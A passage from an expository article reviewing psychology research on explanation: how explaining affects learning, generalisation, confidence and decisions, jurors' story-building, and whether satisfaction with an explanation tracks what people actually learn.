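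People sorted all ten vehicles in each round, for up to 15 rounds, and saw the right answer each time. While studying each vehicle, some people explained why it might be a Dax or a Kez, and others thought aloud. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never managed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

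In tests afterwards, the explainers were better than the others at telling which kind of vehicle a climate feature belonged to, but worse at telling which kind a colour belonged to. This was true even when the pattern was reliable.

A second experiment, with 164 people, replaced vehicles with individuals who often or rarely gave to charity. Each had a name and a photograph, and their age and personality predicted how often they gave. Explaining again increased errors when the patterns had exceptions and made no significant difference when they didn't. Everyone in the comparison group expected to explain the same individuals later, so the extra errors came from explaining while learning rather than from expecting to explain.

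Explaining can also worsen people's memory for details. In the first robot experiment, describers were better than explainers at recognising most of the robots they had studied. *The Hazards of Explanation* cites an older experiment in which people either explained the solutions to riddles or memorised them. The explainers were better at solving similar riddles but remembered fewer of the originals.

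Something similar may happen in young children. Cristine Legare and Lombrozo showed preschoolers a toy in which colourful gears connected a crank to a fan. Some children explained the toy and others observed it for the same length of time. The explainers better understood how it worked, for instance that a gear's size and shape matter. The effect on memory for irrelevant details, such as a gear's colour, is less certain. Lombrozo wrote in 2011 that the observers remembered these details better, but her later review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), reports only that explaining didn't improve memory for them.

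Teachers face the same trade-off. *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a review of when self-explaining helps, describes a growing number of studies in which it improved some aspects of learning and impaired others. In one study, questions that pushed students to explain the concepts improved their grasp of the concepts but made them worse at the procedure. In another, students who had explained causal claims later defended such claims by describing how the cause might produce the effect, and ignored evidence about whether the two went together.

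So whether a teacher should ask for explanations depends on the material. It makes sense to ask a class to explain why ice floats, because the answer applies to many other things. But pupils would probably do better to memorise that the French word for "table" is feminine than to try to explain why.

### Taking an explanation to new cases

People mostly need what they learn for situations they haven't met yet. What an explanation says can affect which new cases they apply what they have learned to, as it did for the fishing experts who thought of a way that tuna might catch a disease.

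Children do this as well. In an experiment that Lombrozo reviews, children aged 3 to 5 watched an experimenter put three blocks on a machine, and two of them switched it on. Half of the children explained why each block did or didn't work, and the others only reported whether it did. The experimenter then opened one of the working blocks, showed them a part hidden inside, and asked which other block had the same part. One looked exactly like the opened block but hadn't worked, while the other looked different but had. Children who had explained were more likely to choose the block that worked, because they expected the hidden part to go with what a block did rather than how it looked.

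Lombrozo reports that in her work with Nicholas Gwynne, mechanistic and functional explanations affected generalisation differently. An invented example shows why they might. Suppose a beetle is green. The mechanistic explanation is that a pigment in the leaves it eats turns it green, and the functional explanation is that being green hides it from birds. Both may be true. Now consider an insect that eats the same leaves at night and spends the day on brown bark. Someone thinking about the pigment will expect it to be green, while someone thinking about the birds will expect it to be brown.

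### Giving explanations and receiving them

Chi and colleagues didn't test whether the pupils would have learned as much if a teacher had simply told them what the septum is for. But they cite a review by Noreen Webb of 19 studies in which pupils learned mathematics or computing in small groups. Pupils who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving them made little difference. This doesn't prove much by itself, because the pupils who explain the work are presumably the ones who already understand it. But Lombrozo cites similar findings that when pupils tutor each other, the tutor often gains more than the pupil being taught.

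Lombrozo also cites Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl, who concluded in a review that explanations from teachers and textbooks are often ineffective. They are more likely to work if they fit what the learner already knows and appeal to general principles, and if the learner can ask questions. A person who explains something to herself gets some of these advantages automatically, since she starts from what she knows and can stop when she gets stuck.

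A learner can also be wrong, and other people can help with that. Robert Siegler studied young children who were learning that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. Some children explained their own answer, some explained the correct answer, and some only found out which answer was correct. The children who explained the correct answer improved the most. Getting the answer from someone else and then explaining it themselves may help children more than leaving both to the teacher or both to the child.

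### Explaining for the best inference

In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman named a familiar kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation". For example, a detective infers the butler's guilt because it would explain the evidence better than any alternative. This reasoning is useful only if the explanation it leads to is likely to be true.

Daniel Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reverse the phrase "inference to the best explanation", proposing that people also engage in "explaining for the best inference". Lombrozo summarises the idea as concerning what explaining does for a person's thinking, rather than the explanation that results. Explaining can lead someone to compare cases or describe them in more general terms, and they keep these benefits even if their explanation is false.

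The robot study shows how this could happen. Explainers used more general words for colours as well as for feet, such as "warm" for a robot's colours. That didn't help them sort the robots, because colour was irrelevant. But someone who thinks of warm colours rather than red and yellow is describing the robots in the right sort of way, and may go on to see that a triangle and an L-shape can both be described as pointy or flat. The other main evidence comes from Chi's pupils, who learned a lot even though many of their explanations were wrong.

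One objection is that people may go on believing a false explanation after it has helped them learn. Chi's pupils were reading a textbook that was always right, so they had a good chance of coming across a sentence that contradicted a wrong explanation. Most people who try to explain a friend's silence or a fall in share prices have no such textbook to check against. Williams and Lombrozo themselves speculate that explaining random events or small, unrepresentative samples could encourage conspiracy theories and social stereotypes.

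The evidence from Chi's pupils is also weaker than it seems. Leaving the wrong explanations out of the count did not change the results, which suggests that they did little harm, but not that they helped. The pupils may have benefited only from their correct explanations. This would fit Siegler's finding that explaining a correct answer helped children more than explaining their own answer, which might be wrong.

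Chi and colleagues didn't know whether self-explaining would help learners who misunderstand what kind of thing a concept refers to. A pupil who is wrong about the route blood takes can correct the error piece by piece. But Chi and colleagues argue that beginners often mistake what kind of thing force, heat or natural selection is, for instance by treating heat as a substance, and then interpret new information to fit that mistake.

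People don't always learn the right answers, even when their false explanations are corrected. The people sorting Dax and Kez vehicles saw the right answer after every attempt, up to 150 times, but half of those who explained a pattern with exceptions still never got all ten vehicles right. Defenders of the proposal therefore can't assume that explaining helps as long as something corrects the false explanations later, though they could reply that the proposal doesn't require a benefit every time.

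## Explanations in prediction and decisions

People who explain why something might happen usually come to think it more likely. This improves their forecasts only if they had underestimated its chances. In several experiments, people made worse choices when they knew what causes what, although such knowledge ought to help with decisions like choosing a diet or a pension.

### Explaining a possibility makes it seem likelier

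In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed evidence that people become more confident that a possibility is true after explaining it or merely imagining it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early study, from 1977, in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later do something specific, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. Explaining the event made participants think it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Other researchers have found the same effect for elections, sporting events and people's own scores on a future anagram test.

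Koehler proposes that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and judge how well it fits the evidence. They would then interpret the evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives while they hold that assumption. An older account, compatible with Koehler's, is that explaining an event gives people supporting reasons that come to mind easily when they later judge how likely it is.

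Greater confidence can make a forecast more accurate. Suppose Maya thinks her team has a 60% chance of finishing a project by June, then raises her estimate to 75% after explaining how it could. If teams like hers finish on time 80% of the time, explaining has improved her forecast. If they do so half the time, her forecast was already too high and explaining has made it worse. The second case may well be common, because people are often already overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite experiments in which answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time.

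### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested what happens when people explain something and then learn the evidence for it was fake. They gave 60 Stanford undergraduates two case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of a failure, with each man's answers to a test of how willing he was to take risks. Half the students read that the successful firefighter took risks and the failure avoided them. The other half read the reverse. All 60 then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found.

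The researchers then told 40 of these students that the case studies were fictitious and that chance had decided which version each student read. Finally, all the students estimated how often successful and failed firefighters would choose the risky option. The table shows how many percentage points higher their estimates were for successful firefighters.

| What the case studies suggested | Not told they were fictitious | Told they were fictitious |
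|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers do better | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| Cautious people do better | −14.2 | −1.3 |

Another 10 students, who didn't learn which firefighter had succeeded and didn't explain anything, averaged 25.5.

Before the correction, the two groups were 66 points apart. Afterwards they were still 37 points apart, although the gap should have closed completely because they no longer had any evidence to disagree about. Anderson and colleagues say discrediting the evidence had only a minimal impact. That seems a little strong, since the correction closed over 40% of the gap on this measure and about 30% on the other two.

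The researchers had assigned the students to the two groups at random, yet the groups held conflicting beliefs about whether risk-takers make better firefighters. Those beliefs couldn't both be right, so something went wrong, whatever the true answer is.

This experiment can't show that explaining made the students' beliefs survive, because all 60 students who learned which firefighter had succeeded also wrote an explanation. In a second experiment, only some students wrote one. Anderson and colleagues conclude from both experiments that explaining may be part of the reason such beliefs survive. They compare the students to a scientist who has explained why early humans might have lived in some region. If the fossil evidence turns out to be worthless, the explanation still makes it seem likely that early humans lived there.

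In the students' defence, explaining may have reminded them of things that are true. Firefighters need boldness to go into burning buildings and caution to know when to stay out. A student who thought of only one of these had a real reason for her belief but overlooked a reason against it.

### Explaining more than one outcome

An obvious remedy is to explain the opposite outcome too. Several earlier studies had found that people who did this leaned less towards the outcome they had explained first. Hirt and Markman asked why this works, and whether the second outcome had to be the opposite of the first.

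They considered three possibilities. People might average the two outcomes they had explained. They might become confused and choose the middle of the scale. Or explaining a second outcome might make them realise the future is hard to predict, so they start imagining other outcomes.

These accounts are easier to tell apart when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a special-education pupil joins an ordinary class, where his work might improve, stay the same or get worse. Ann explains why it might improve and then why it might stay the same. Ben explains why it might get worse and then why it might stay the same. If people average, Ann will be more hopeful than Ben. If people get confused, both will choose the middle of the scale. If people imagine the whole range of outcomes, both will favour the outcome that is easiest to imagine, even if it is at one end of the scale.

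Hirt and Markman's experiments supported the third possibility. People who explained two outcomes made less biased judgments even when the two weren't opposites, and they had also considered outcomes they weren't asked to explain. The effect depended on how plausible the second outcome seemed, so explaining a far-fetched alternative may not help much.

"Less biased" here means that people leaned less towards the outcome they had explained, but their predictions might still have been wrong. Hirt and Markman also cite studies, including one by Koriat and colleagues, in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence. These studies are better evidence of improvement, because overconfidence is the gap between how sure people are and how often they are right. But people can narrow that gap by becoming less sure, without getting more answers right.

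### When knowing the causes makes choices worse

In these experiments, people mostly came up with the explanations themselves. When making everyday choices, they more often get information about causes from someone else, such as a doctor or a newspaper.

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 Americans to advise Jane, who wants to avoid gaining weight in her first year at college. She could take a 30-minute walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. Some participants saw only the question, while others also saw a text or a diagram about what affects body weight.

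The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it affects weight most directly. Without extra information, 88.8% of people chose it, compared with 82.7% of people given the text and 80.1% of people given the diagram. Most of the others chose the weekend walk. People who said the diagram had helped them were no more accurate than people who said it hadn't.

A question about diabetes had the opposite result. In it, Bob has just learned that he has type 2 diabetes and is about to meet his friends at a fast-food restaurant. The best of four suggestions was to order a chicken salad and ask his friends to go for a bike ride. Among people who didn't have diabetes, 69.9% chose it without a diagram and 86.6% with one.

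Zheng and colleagues suspected that causal information helps people who know little about a subject but confuses people who already have ideas about it. Nearly everyone has ideas about weight, but few people have any about managing diabetes. In a further experiment, the diagram lowered the share of people who were very confident from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question and raised it from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question. Confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy, which is more encouraging than the firefighter result.

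The familiarity of the topic seems to matter, but nobody has shown convincingly that a particular person's experience does. Among people who had type 2 diabetes, 8 of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who cared for someone with diabetes presumably knew something about it too, yet their accuracy rose from 61% to 87% with the diagram. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked how a man close to retirement should reduce the risk to his savings. Causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not people had experience of managing a pension.

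People answered about 80% of questions correctly when the causal information was about something unfamiliar, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches or aliens who plant thoughts in each other's minds. An inability to read the diagrams therefore doesn't explain the harm.

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) gave 337 Americans questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes, and asked them to write down their reasoning. People were right 61.6% of the time with no extra information, 53.5% when it was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram. People given text did worse when it partly matched their existing beliefs. Among people given a diagram, those who did best had no strong beliefs and relied on the diagram alone. Combining new information with old beliefs may be hard, but the researchers call the study exploratory,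 and people with different beliefs may differ in other ways.

Participants' written reasons also raise some doubt about how the researchers marked the answers. One person argued that a healthy diet is hard because it takes effort every day, while exercising three times a week is easier. Someone who recommends a walk because Jane will actually take it isn't obviously reasoning badly. But flawed marking can't explain why the information lowered accuracy, since the researchers marked everyone by the same rule.

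### What people want to know and what they need

The diagrams in the 2020 experiments included causes that were irrelevant to the best answer. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested whether these causes were the problem by comparing a complex diagram of a subject with a simple one that contained only the causes needed for the decision. The complex diagram for body weight was a cut-down version of a British government map of obesity, which has over 100 factors.

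Their other experiments used 12 everyday topics, such as buying a house or raising money for charity. In two of these experiments, they added a third kind of diagram, the simple one with two extra factors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | No diagram | Simple | Simple plus two factors | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Body weight | 68.3 | 84.1 | – | 68.1 |
| 2: Twelve topics | 59.0 | 72.5 | – | 60.4 |
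| 4: Twelve topics | 54.0 | 74.6 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
| 5: Twelve topics, people choose | 64.6 | 80.2 | 77.0 | 69.7 |

Simple diagrams helped a lot, even on familiar subjects, while complex ones were no better than having no diagram. In the fourth experiment, just two extra factors removed over half of the benefit. Kleinberg and Marsh also tried colouring the relevant part of the complex diagram orange. On the 12 topics, this raised accuracy to 81.1%, compared with 65.1% without the colour. People can apparently use a complex diagram if they know which part is relevant.

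In the fifth experiment, 800 people chose before each question how much information they wanted. Their most common choice was the simple diagram, which was also the most useful option, but they chose it only 42% of the time. They chose two extra factors 23% of the time, no information 21% and the complex diagram 14%. People who wanted no information were the most confident on average and the least accurate. Because people chose for themselves, differences between the people who chose each option could partly explain the differences in accuracy. But the four options ranked in the same order for accuracy in the fourth experiment, where the researchers assigned the diagrams at random.

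However, Kleinberg and Marsh had to know the best answer before they could draw a simple diagram, and the diagram pointed people towards it. One of their questions shows what can happen when the best answer isn't clear. In it, Daniel wants to lose weight, and he likes to watch television and cook at weekends. The simple diagram showed that food advertisements affect diet, which affects weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people advised him to add vegetables to his recipes and 1% told him to fast-forward through the commercials. With the simple diagram, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% the commercials.

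Kleinberg and Marsh left this question out of their accuracy scores because either answer was defensible. But in the 2020 weight question, the most direct cause counted as correct, and by that rule the simple diagram made people's answers much worse here. A simple diagram seems to move people towards whatever it shows, so its value depends on how well the person who drew it understood the decision.

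### The stories jurors tell themselves

Jurors hear evidence in pieces, from two sides that want different verdicts, and have nobody neutral to pick out the relevant causes for them. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors make sense of the evidence by building a story.

In the story model, a juror first arranges the evidence into a sequence of events and fills the gaps with what she knows about how people behave. She learns from the judge what each possible verdict requires. Then she chooses the verdict that best fits her story. She believes a story more firmly if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent, and has no good alternative.

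Suppose a restaurant burns down a month after its owner increased the insurance. The police find a can of petrol in his garage, and a witness saw him near the restaurant that night. One juror concludes that he was in debt and set the fire for the insurance money. Another concludes that he bought the petrol for his lawnmower and came out because he heard the alarm. Both stories fit the evidence and include something no witness said, but the first leads to a conviction and the second to an acquittal.

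Pennington and Hastie tested the model partly by changing the order of the evidence. Mock jurors convicted more often when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's evidence came witness by witness than when the two orders were swapped. Both groups heard the same evidence, so the side whose story was easier to build had an advantage unrelated to the facts.

The model fits the research on confidence well. Tešić and Hahn cite Pennington and Hastie alongside Koehler as evidence that explaining an event makes people more confident in it. In a trial, the defence can use a version of Hirt and Markman's remedy by offering a second story. If their results carry over to juries, offering a plausible second story should work better than only pointing out flaws in the first.

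### The satisfying expert

Some evidence is too technical for jurors to fit into a story without help. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) studied how jurors respond to an expert who explains it. In three studies, 1,853 people online read about the trial of a highway patrol officer accused of murdering a student, based on a real case from the 1980s. An expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door handle was the officer's. Participants gave a verdict and rated how satisfying they found the explanation, from 1 to 7.

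In the first two studies, the researchers varied the expert's qualifications and whether the expert had handled the evidence. In the second, they also varied the expert's gender. The testimony was otherwise nearly identical. None of these differences consistently affected verdicts, but satisfaction predicted verdicts in all three studies. Each extra point of satisfaction multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88 in the first study, 1.53 in the second and 1.44 in the third.

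Gittings and colleagues say the first figure means jurors were almost twice as likely to vote guilty, but it is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a juror has a 50% chance of voting guilty, her odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.88 gives 1.88 to 1, which is a probability of 1.88 ÷ 2.88, or about 65%. The figure from the third study would raise her probability to 59%.

These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. Participants gave their verdict before they rated the explanation, and someone who has just voted guilty has a reason to think well of the expert whose evidence supports that verdict. Or some participants may have trusted DNA evidence more from the start, which would make them both more satisfied with the explanation and more willing to convict.

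The third study tested cause and effect directly. The researchers rewrote the testimony for half of the participants so that the expert sounded less confident and less clear, and kept saying "like". The conclusion and the reasons for it stayed the same, and the length changed by no more than nine words. Average satisfaction fell from 6.06 to 5.67, and participants thought the expert had less expertise. But the rewriting had no significant overall effect on verdicts.

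Gittings and colleagues do report an indirect effect, in which clearer testimony made the witness seem more expert, and people who saw the witness as more expert were more likely to convict. The first step comes from a randomised comparison, but the second is another correlation. They suggest that a bigger difference between the two versions of the testimony would have changed more verdicts. That may be true, since even the less clear version scored well above the middle of the scale, but they would have to test it.

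Even a clear effect on verdicts wouldn't have shown that satisfaction misleads jurors, because there was no independently correct verdict to compare theirs with, and the expert's conclusion was the same throughout. Jurors may also be reasonable to give less weight to a hesitant expert, since experts sometimes hesitate when they have doubts. To test accuracy, researchers would have to vary the quality of the science as well as the delivery, for instance by having some experts explain a sound DNA test and others a contaminated one. Then they could see whether a fluent expert makes jurors more likely to accept the contaminated one.

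## Why explanations satisfy, and whether satisfaction tracks learning

The jurors who read about the DNA evidence rated how satisfying the expert's explanation was. A high rating might mean that a juror had learned how the evidence worked, or only that she felt she had. Psychologists have studied how often this feeling accompanies learning, mostly using explanations from textbooks rather than trials.

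### The feeling and the ability

Satisfaction with an explanation is a feeling, usually a pleasant one, whereas understanding an explanation means being able to use it, for instance to answer a new question.

*Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) gives the example of the pyramids. In 2014 researchers proposed that the Egyptians moved the huge stones on sleds and poured water on the sand to reduce friction. The idea fits laboratory tests and a tomb painting of a figure pouring water in front of a sled. Many readers will find this explanation satisfying. A reader who also understands it can work out that the workers would have had to pull harder if the water had run out.

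Gopnik thinks the feelings that come with explaining arise from a "theory drive", which makes children and scientists use the same mental system for working out what causes what. Children use it through play, and scientists through experiments. According to *Explanations as orgasms*, a Cognition and Culture blog post on her theory, she calls the curiosity that starts the search "hmm" and the pleasure of finding an answer "aha".

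The post's title refers to Gopnik's comparison of explanation with sex. Orgasm gives people a reason to have sex, which leads to reproduction whether or not they want children. Similarly, the "aha" gives people a reason to look for explanations, and they end up with better theories whether or not they were after any. Gopnik accepts that the feeling doesn't always come with a better theory, just as orgasm doesn't always lead to conception.

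The blogger agrees that psychologists have neglected these feelings but doubts that children are little scientists. The feeling could still be a reward even if they aren't.

### Two accounts of the reward

Gopnik's comparison leaves open how precise the reward is. Liquin and Lombrozo describe two possibilities by comparing explanations to food. If appetite were finely tuned, people would most enjoy the foods that nourish them best. If it were crude, they might prefer cake to lentils, but they would still enjoy eating and would get enough nutrients if the available food was decent.

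On the cruder account, called brute motivation, satisfaction keeps people inquiring, but how satisfying they find a particular explanation is unrelated to how much they learn from it. On the aligned motivation account, people find an explanation more satisfying when it teaches them more that is new and useful about what they asked.

On both accounts, the feeling of satisfaction helps people learn in the long run. The accounts differ on whether the more satisfying of two explanations is likely to have taught you more, which matters to anyone who uses satisfaction to choose between explanations.

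People seem to be more curious when they expect to learn something useful. Few people, for example, wonder why a particular tree is 57 feet tall. Liquin and Lombrozo's *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* found in three studies with 867 people that these expectations predicted curiosity better than surprise or novelty did. Satisfaction is a harder test of whether such feelings track actual learning, because it comes after the answer, when researchers can check what the person has learned.

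### What people think they learned

In the first of their five studies from 2022, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 184 Americans each the answers to four questions, such as why some stars explode, from a children's reference book. Participants rated on seven-point scales how satisfying each answer was, how much it had taught them and how useful it would be, among other things. In the second study, 396 people each read one explanation from an introductory textbook, such as why the angle of the sun affects the seasons.

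The table shows how strongly four of these ratings went with satisfaction, holding constant the other ratings and people's interest in and knowledge of the topic. A coefficient of 0.3 means that when a rating was one standard deviation higher, satisfaction was typically 0.3 standard deviations higher.

| Rating of the explanation | Study 1: children's book | Study 2: textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| It taught me something new | 0.13 | 0.31 |
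| It contains something to learn, even if I knew it | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| It will be useful to me | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| It reveals a general pattern | 0.15 | 0.18 |

All of these except the 0.07 are statistically significant. People rated nearly all the textbook explanations as containing a lot to learn, which may be why that rating no longer made a difference in the second study. The coefficients for simplicity, breadth and needing an expert to answer were all 0.15 or less.

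People are therefore more satisfied when they think they have learned something useful, as the aligned account predicts. They may also be more satisfied when they already wanted the answer. In *Inquiry, Theory-Formation, and the Phenomenology of Explanation*, a forerunner of these studies, Liquin and Lombrozo found that people who were more curious about a question beforehand were somewhat more satisfied with its answer (coefficient 0.19).

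### What the tests showed

People in the second study also took a four-question multiple-choice test. In the third study, 320 people read textbook explanations and then typed what they remembered, as if explaining it to someone else, before taking the multiple-choice test. A program scored how closely their answers matched the meaning of the original explanations. An independent reader also rated how much understanding 100 of these answers showed, and her ratings agreed moderately with the program's scores.

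The fourth study measured recall again, this time with 525 people and a mix of good and bad explanations. The bad ones didn't answer the question, for example because they were circular. The table shows how strongly each test score correlated with satisfaction.

| Study and test | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Multiple choice | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| 3: Multiple choice | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.13 |
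| 3: Recall | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| 4: Recall of good explanations | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| 4: Recall of bad explanations | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.05 |

Satisfaction had no detectable connection with multiple-choice scores. It had a weak connection with recall, but this disappeared for bad explanations. In the third study, people who later remembered nothing about an explanation had rated it, on average, only 0.56 points less satisfying than people who remembered something.

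People were no better at judging their learning directly. In the second study, how much they thought they had learned was unrelated to their test scores (a coefficient of −0.04). If people can't tell how much they have learned, satisfaction that follows their impression of it can't be an accurate guide to learning either.

The tests had faults that could have hidden a real connection. They had only four questions, and without a test beforehand, a high score might reflect what someone already knew. The textbook explanations were all fairly good, so there was little difference in quality for satisfaction to track. Liquin and Lombrozo also acknowledge that they never asked people to use an explanation to predict something or plan a way to change it, which is the ability that matters most for understanding. Their results show that satisfaction is a poor guide to what people will remember a few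 minutes later, but they are weaker evidence on whether it is a guide to understanding.

The fourth study also offers some support for the aligned account. People found the good explanations much more satisfying than the bad ones (a coefficient of 0.46) and remembered them more accurately (0.23), so they could evidently tell a real answer from an empty one to some extent. Satisfaction was a much worse guide to which of several good explanations they had taken in.

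### Counting the crowds in Bamberg

A more recent experiment found that felt and tested understanding did go together. The old town of Bamberg, Germany, gets nearly 8 million day tourists a year, and a city project counts pedestrians with sensors that detect their phones' Wi-Fi signals. In *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context*, Waclawek, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) studied how to explain this counting so that people could give informed consent.

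They showed 197 people online one of two explanations, each made up of four captioned pictures. The functional explanation said that the data would help the city improve pedestrian traffic. The mechanistic one described how the sensors collect and store the data. Participants then rated how well they understood the project and answered five multiple-choice questions. These were the average scores out of 10:

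| | Functional | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | 7.88 | 7.07 |
| Tested understanding | 7.74 | 6.95 |

Both differences are statistically significant, and the second contradicts the researchers' prediction that the type of explanation wouldn't affect tested understanding. Here the explanation that made people feel they understood more also helped them answer more questions correctly. Tested understanding predicted whether people would accept the project, partly because people who understood it better also trusted it more. Felt understanding didn't predict acceptance once the researchers took test scores into account.

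This is encouraging, but averages can rise on both measures without the same people scoring high on both. The correlation between people's felt and tested understanding was 0.25, so felt understanding accounted for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. This is still a stronger relationship than Liquin and Lombrozo found between people's test scores and how much they thought they had learned.

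The comparison between the two explanations isn't entirely fair, either. Waclawek and colleagues marked each answer according to what that person's explanation had covered, so the two groups in effect took slightly different tests. The mechanistic explanation also used more technical language, which may have made it harder to understand for reasons unrelated to mechanisms. Most participants were students, and in an earlier study with 90 people on the streets of Bamberg, the difference in felt understanding wasn't significant.

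### Details that add nothing

In their fourth study, Liquin and Lombrozo examined a preference that seems plainly irrational. Earlier experiments had found that people prefer explanations with reductive information, which is detail about the smaller parts of the thing being explained, such as brain regions in an explanation of behaviour. People prefer these explanations even when experts say the detail doesn't help to answer the question.

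People again preferred explanations with irrelevant details, though this preference was small (a coefficient of 0.10) compared with their preference for good explanations over bad ones. The details did not improve recall, but people who read them thought they had learned more about the thing being explained.

The researchers then divided the effect of the details on satisfaction into a part that went through this impression of having learned (0.16) and a part that didn't, which was practically zero (−0.001). A further analysis separated learning about the topic from learning in general, and only learning about the topic mattered. So people seem to like scientific detail because they believe, wrongly, that it helps to answer the question, rather than for its own sake.

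The same analysis gave a different result when it compared good explanations with bad ones. Perceived learning accounted for part of people's preference for good explanations (0.19), but a larger part (0.57) remained. People must have had some other reason to prefer them, and an obvious candidate is that they noticed the bad ones were circular.

### A fake assessment

All of this assumes that people are satisfied because they think they have learned something, but they might instead conclude that they have learned a lot because they are satisfied. The fifth study used some deception to test both possibilities with 204 people.

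Half of the participants took an "assessment" that would supposedly identify which explanations they would learn most from. They then read ten explanations from the children's book, each with a label, which the researchers had assigned at random, predicting high or low learning. People thought they had learned more from the explanations with the high label (a coefficient of 0.22) and found them more satisfying (0.24). The labels had no significant effect on how much the explanations reminded people of a film or television programme, so people weren't simply rating those with the high label higher on every question.

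For the other half, the fake assessment supposedly predicted satisfaction instead. A label predicting high satisfaction made people more satisfied and also made them think they had learned more (0.29). So satisfaction and perceived learning seem to influence each other.

Liquin and Lombrozo think that people don't treat satisfaction and perceived learning as the same thing, because the two ratings were far from perfectly correlated. The large preference for good explanations that remained in the fourth study also supports this view.

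However, the fifth study weakens the finding about irrelevant details. Dividing up an effect as the researchers did is valid only if perceived learning affects satisfaction and not the reverse. They set aside a similar analysis in the fifth study for this reason, and they call their fourth-study analyses tentative. Perhaps people enjoyed reading about the brain regions and then decided that they had learned something.

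### Picky with a purpose

Liquin and Lombrozo conclude that the truth is somewhere between the two accounts, a view they call imperfectly aligned motivation. On this view, people find explanations satisfying when they think they are learning, so satisfaction is a good guide to learning only when they judge their learning correctly.

Satisfaction may also affect what people look into next. In the second study, people who were more satisfied were also more curious about follow-up questions on the same topic (coefficient 0.32) and, to a lesser extent, about questions on other topics (0.17). The researchers suggest that a good answer makes people think well of its source as well as the topic. For example, someone who liked a book's explanation of the seasons might want to read its chapter on electricity.

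In 2023 the same two psychologists went further and proposed that people are "picky with a purpose". They suggest that explaining is a good way to learn because people are so selective about what they ask and which answers they accept. A cook may ask why her pie crust is soggy, but she won't ask why the clock showed 1:37 when she noticed the problem, and she won't accept the Big Bang as the explanation for the soggy crust.

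This seems to conflict with the finding that satisfaction is a poor guide to learning. They reply that pickiness can help indirectly, and that much of the benefit may come from dissatisfaction. The people who explained glorps and drents, for example, benefited from not settling for the obvious rule, whether or not the pleasure they felt at the end was a reliable sign of learning. Sometimes enjoying explanations that teach nothing at the time may even be an advantage, since a line of inquiry that looks useless can prove useful years later.

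The best evidence for the proposal concerns curiosity. In one experiment, people were more curious about a question when a mathematical model calculated that they stood to learn more from the answer. The two psychologists acknowledge that the long-term benefit of satisfaction is still mostly a hypothesis. The people who kept looking for a pattern in Dax and Kez vehicles were also picky, and their pickiness made them learn more slowly.

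They also discuss cases that don't seem to fit. A riddle can be satisfying even though everyone knows the answer is useless, much as sugar-free sweets still taste sweet. People can also learn without being satisfied. Someone with access to a neural network that makes accurate predictions might learn a lot from it, and know that she has, without feeling that it has explained anything. Their proposal covers only learning why or how something is the case, so the second example isn't a counterexample. But the proposal then depends on a clear line between explanatory learning and other kinds, and there is no agreement on where that line falls.

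### Whether the feeling is evidence

Many philosophers of science in Hempel's tradition had little interest in the sense of understanding, or SOU. The University of Pittsburgh's *What's a SOU worth?* (2010), a report on a talk by the philosopher J. D. Trout, describes their view that it is only a by-product of explanation. Trout thinks the feeling does real damage.

Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), argues that scientists and laypeople treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good one. He traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which makes an event seem predictable once we know that it happened. If a company fails and a columnist blames its expensive new headquarters, the failure can seem inevitable, and we feel that we understand it. If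 the company had succeeded, we might have felt the same about an explanation of its success.

Doctors who once blamed disease on an imbalance of bodily fluids presumably felt that they understood it, an example of what Trout calls "counterfeit understanding". *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) similarly argues that scientists today may overestimate how deeply they understand things, just as other people do.

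Trout asks an awkward question about his own view in Loyola University Chicago's *Interview with Dr. J.D. Trout*. If scientists accept explanations because of a feeling that is unreliable and easy to come by, why has science been so successful? Part of the answer must be that even when a scientist adopts an idea because it feels right, other scientists will run experiments that can show it to be wrong.

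The philosopher Henk de Regt replied to Trout in 2004. He accepts that the feeling of understanding can mislead but denies that understanding is only a feeling. Scientists also have to be able to use a theory to explain anything with it, and that ability matters to science even if the feeling doesn't. For example, a physicist who understands the theory of gases can see, without doing a calculation, that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside.

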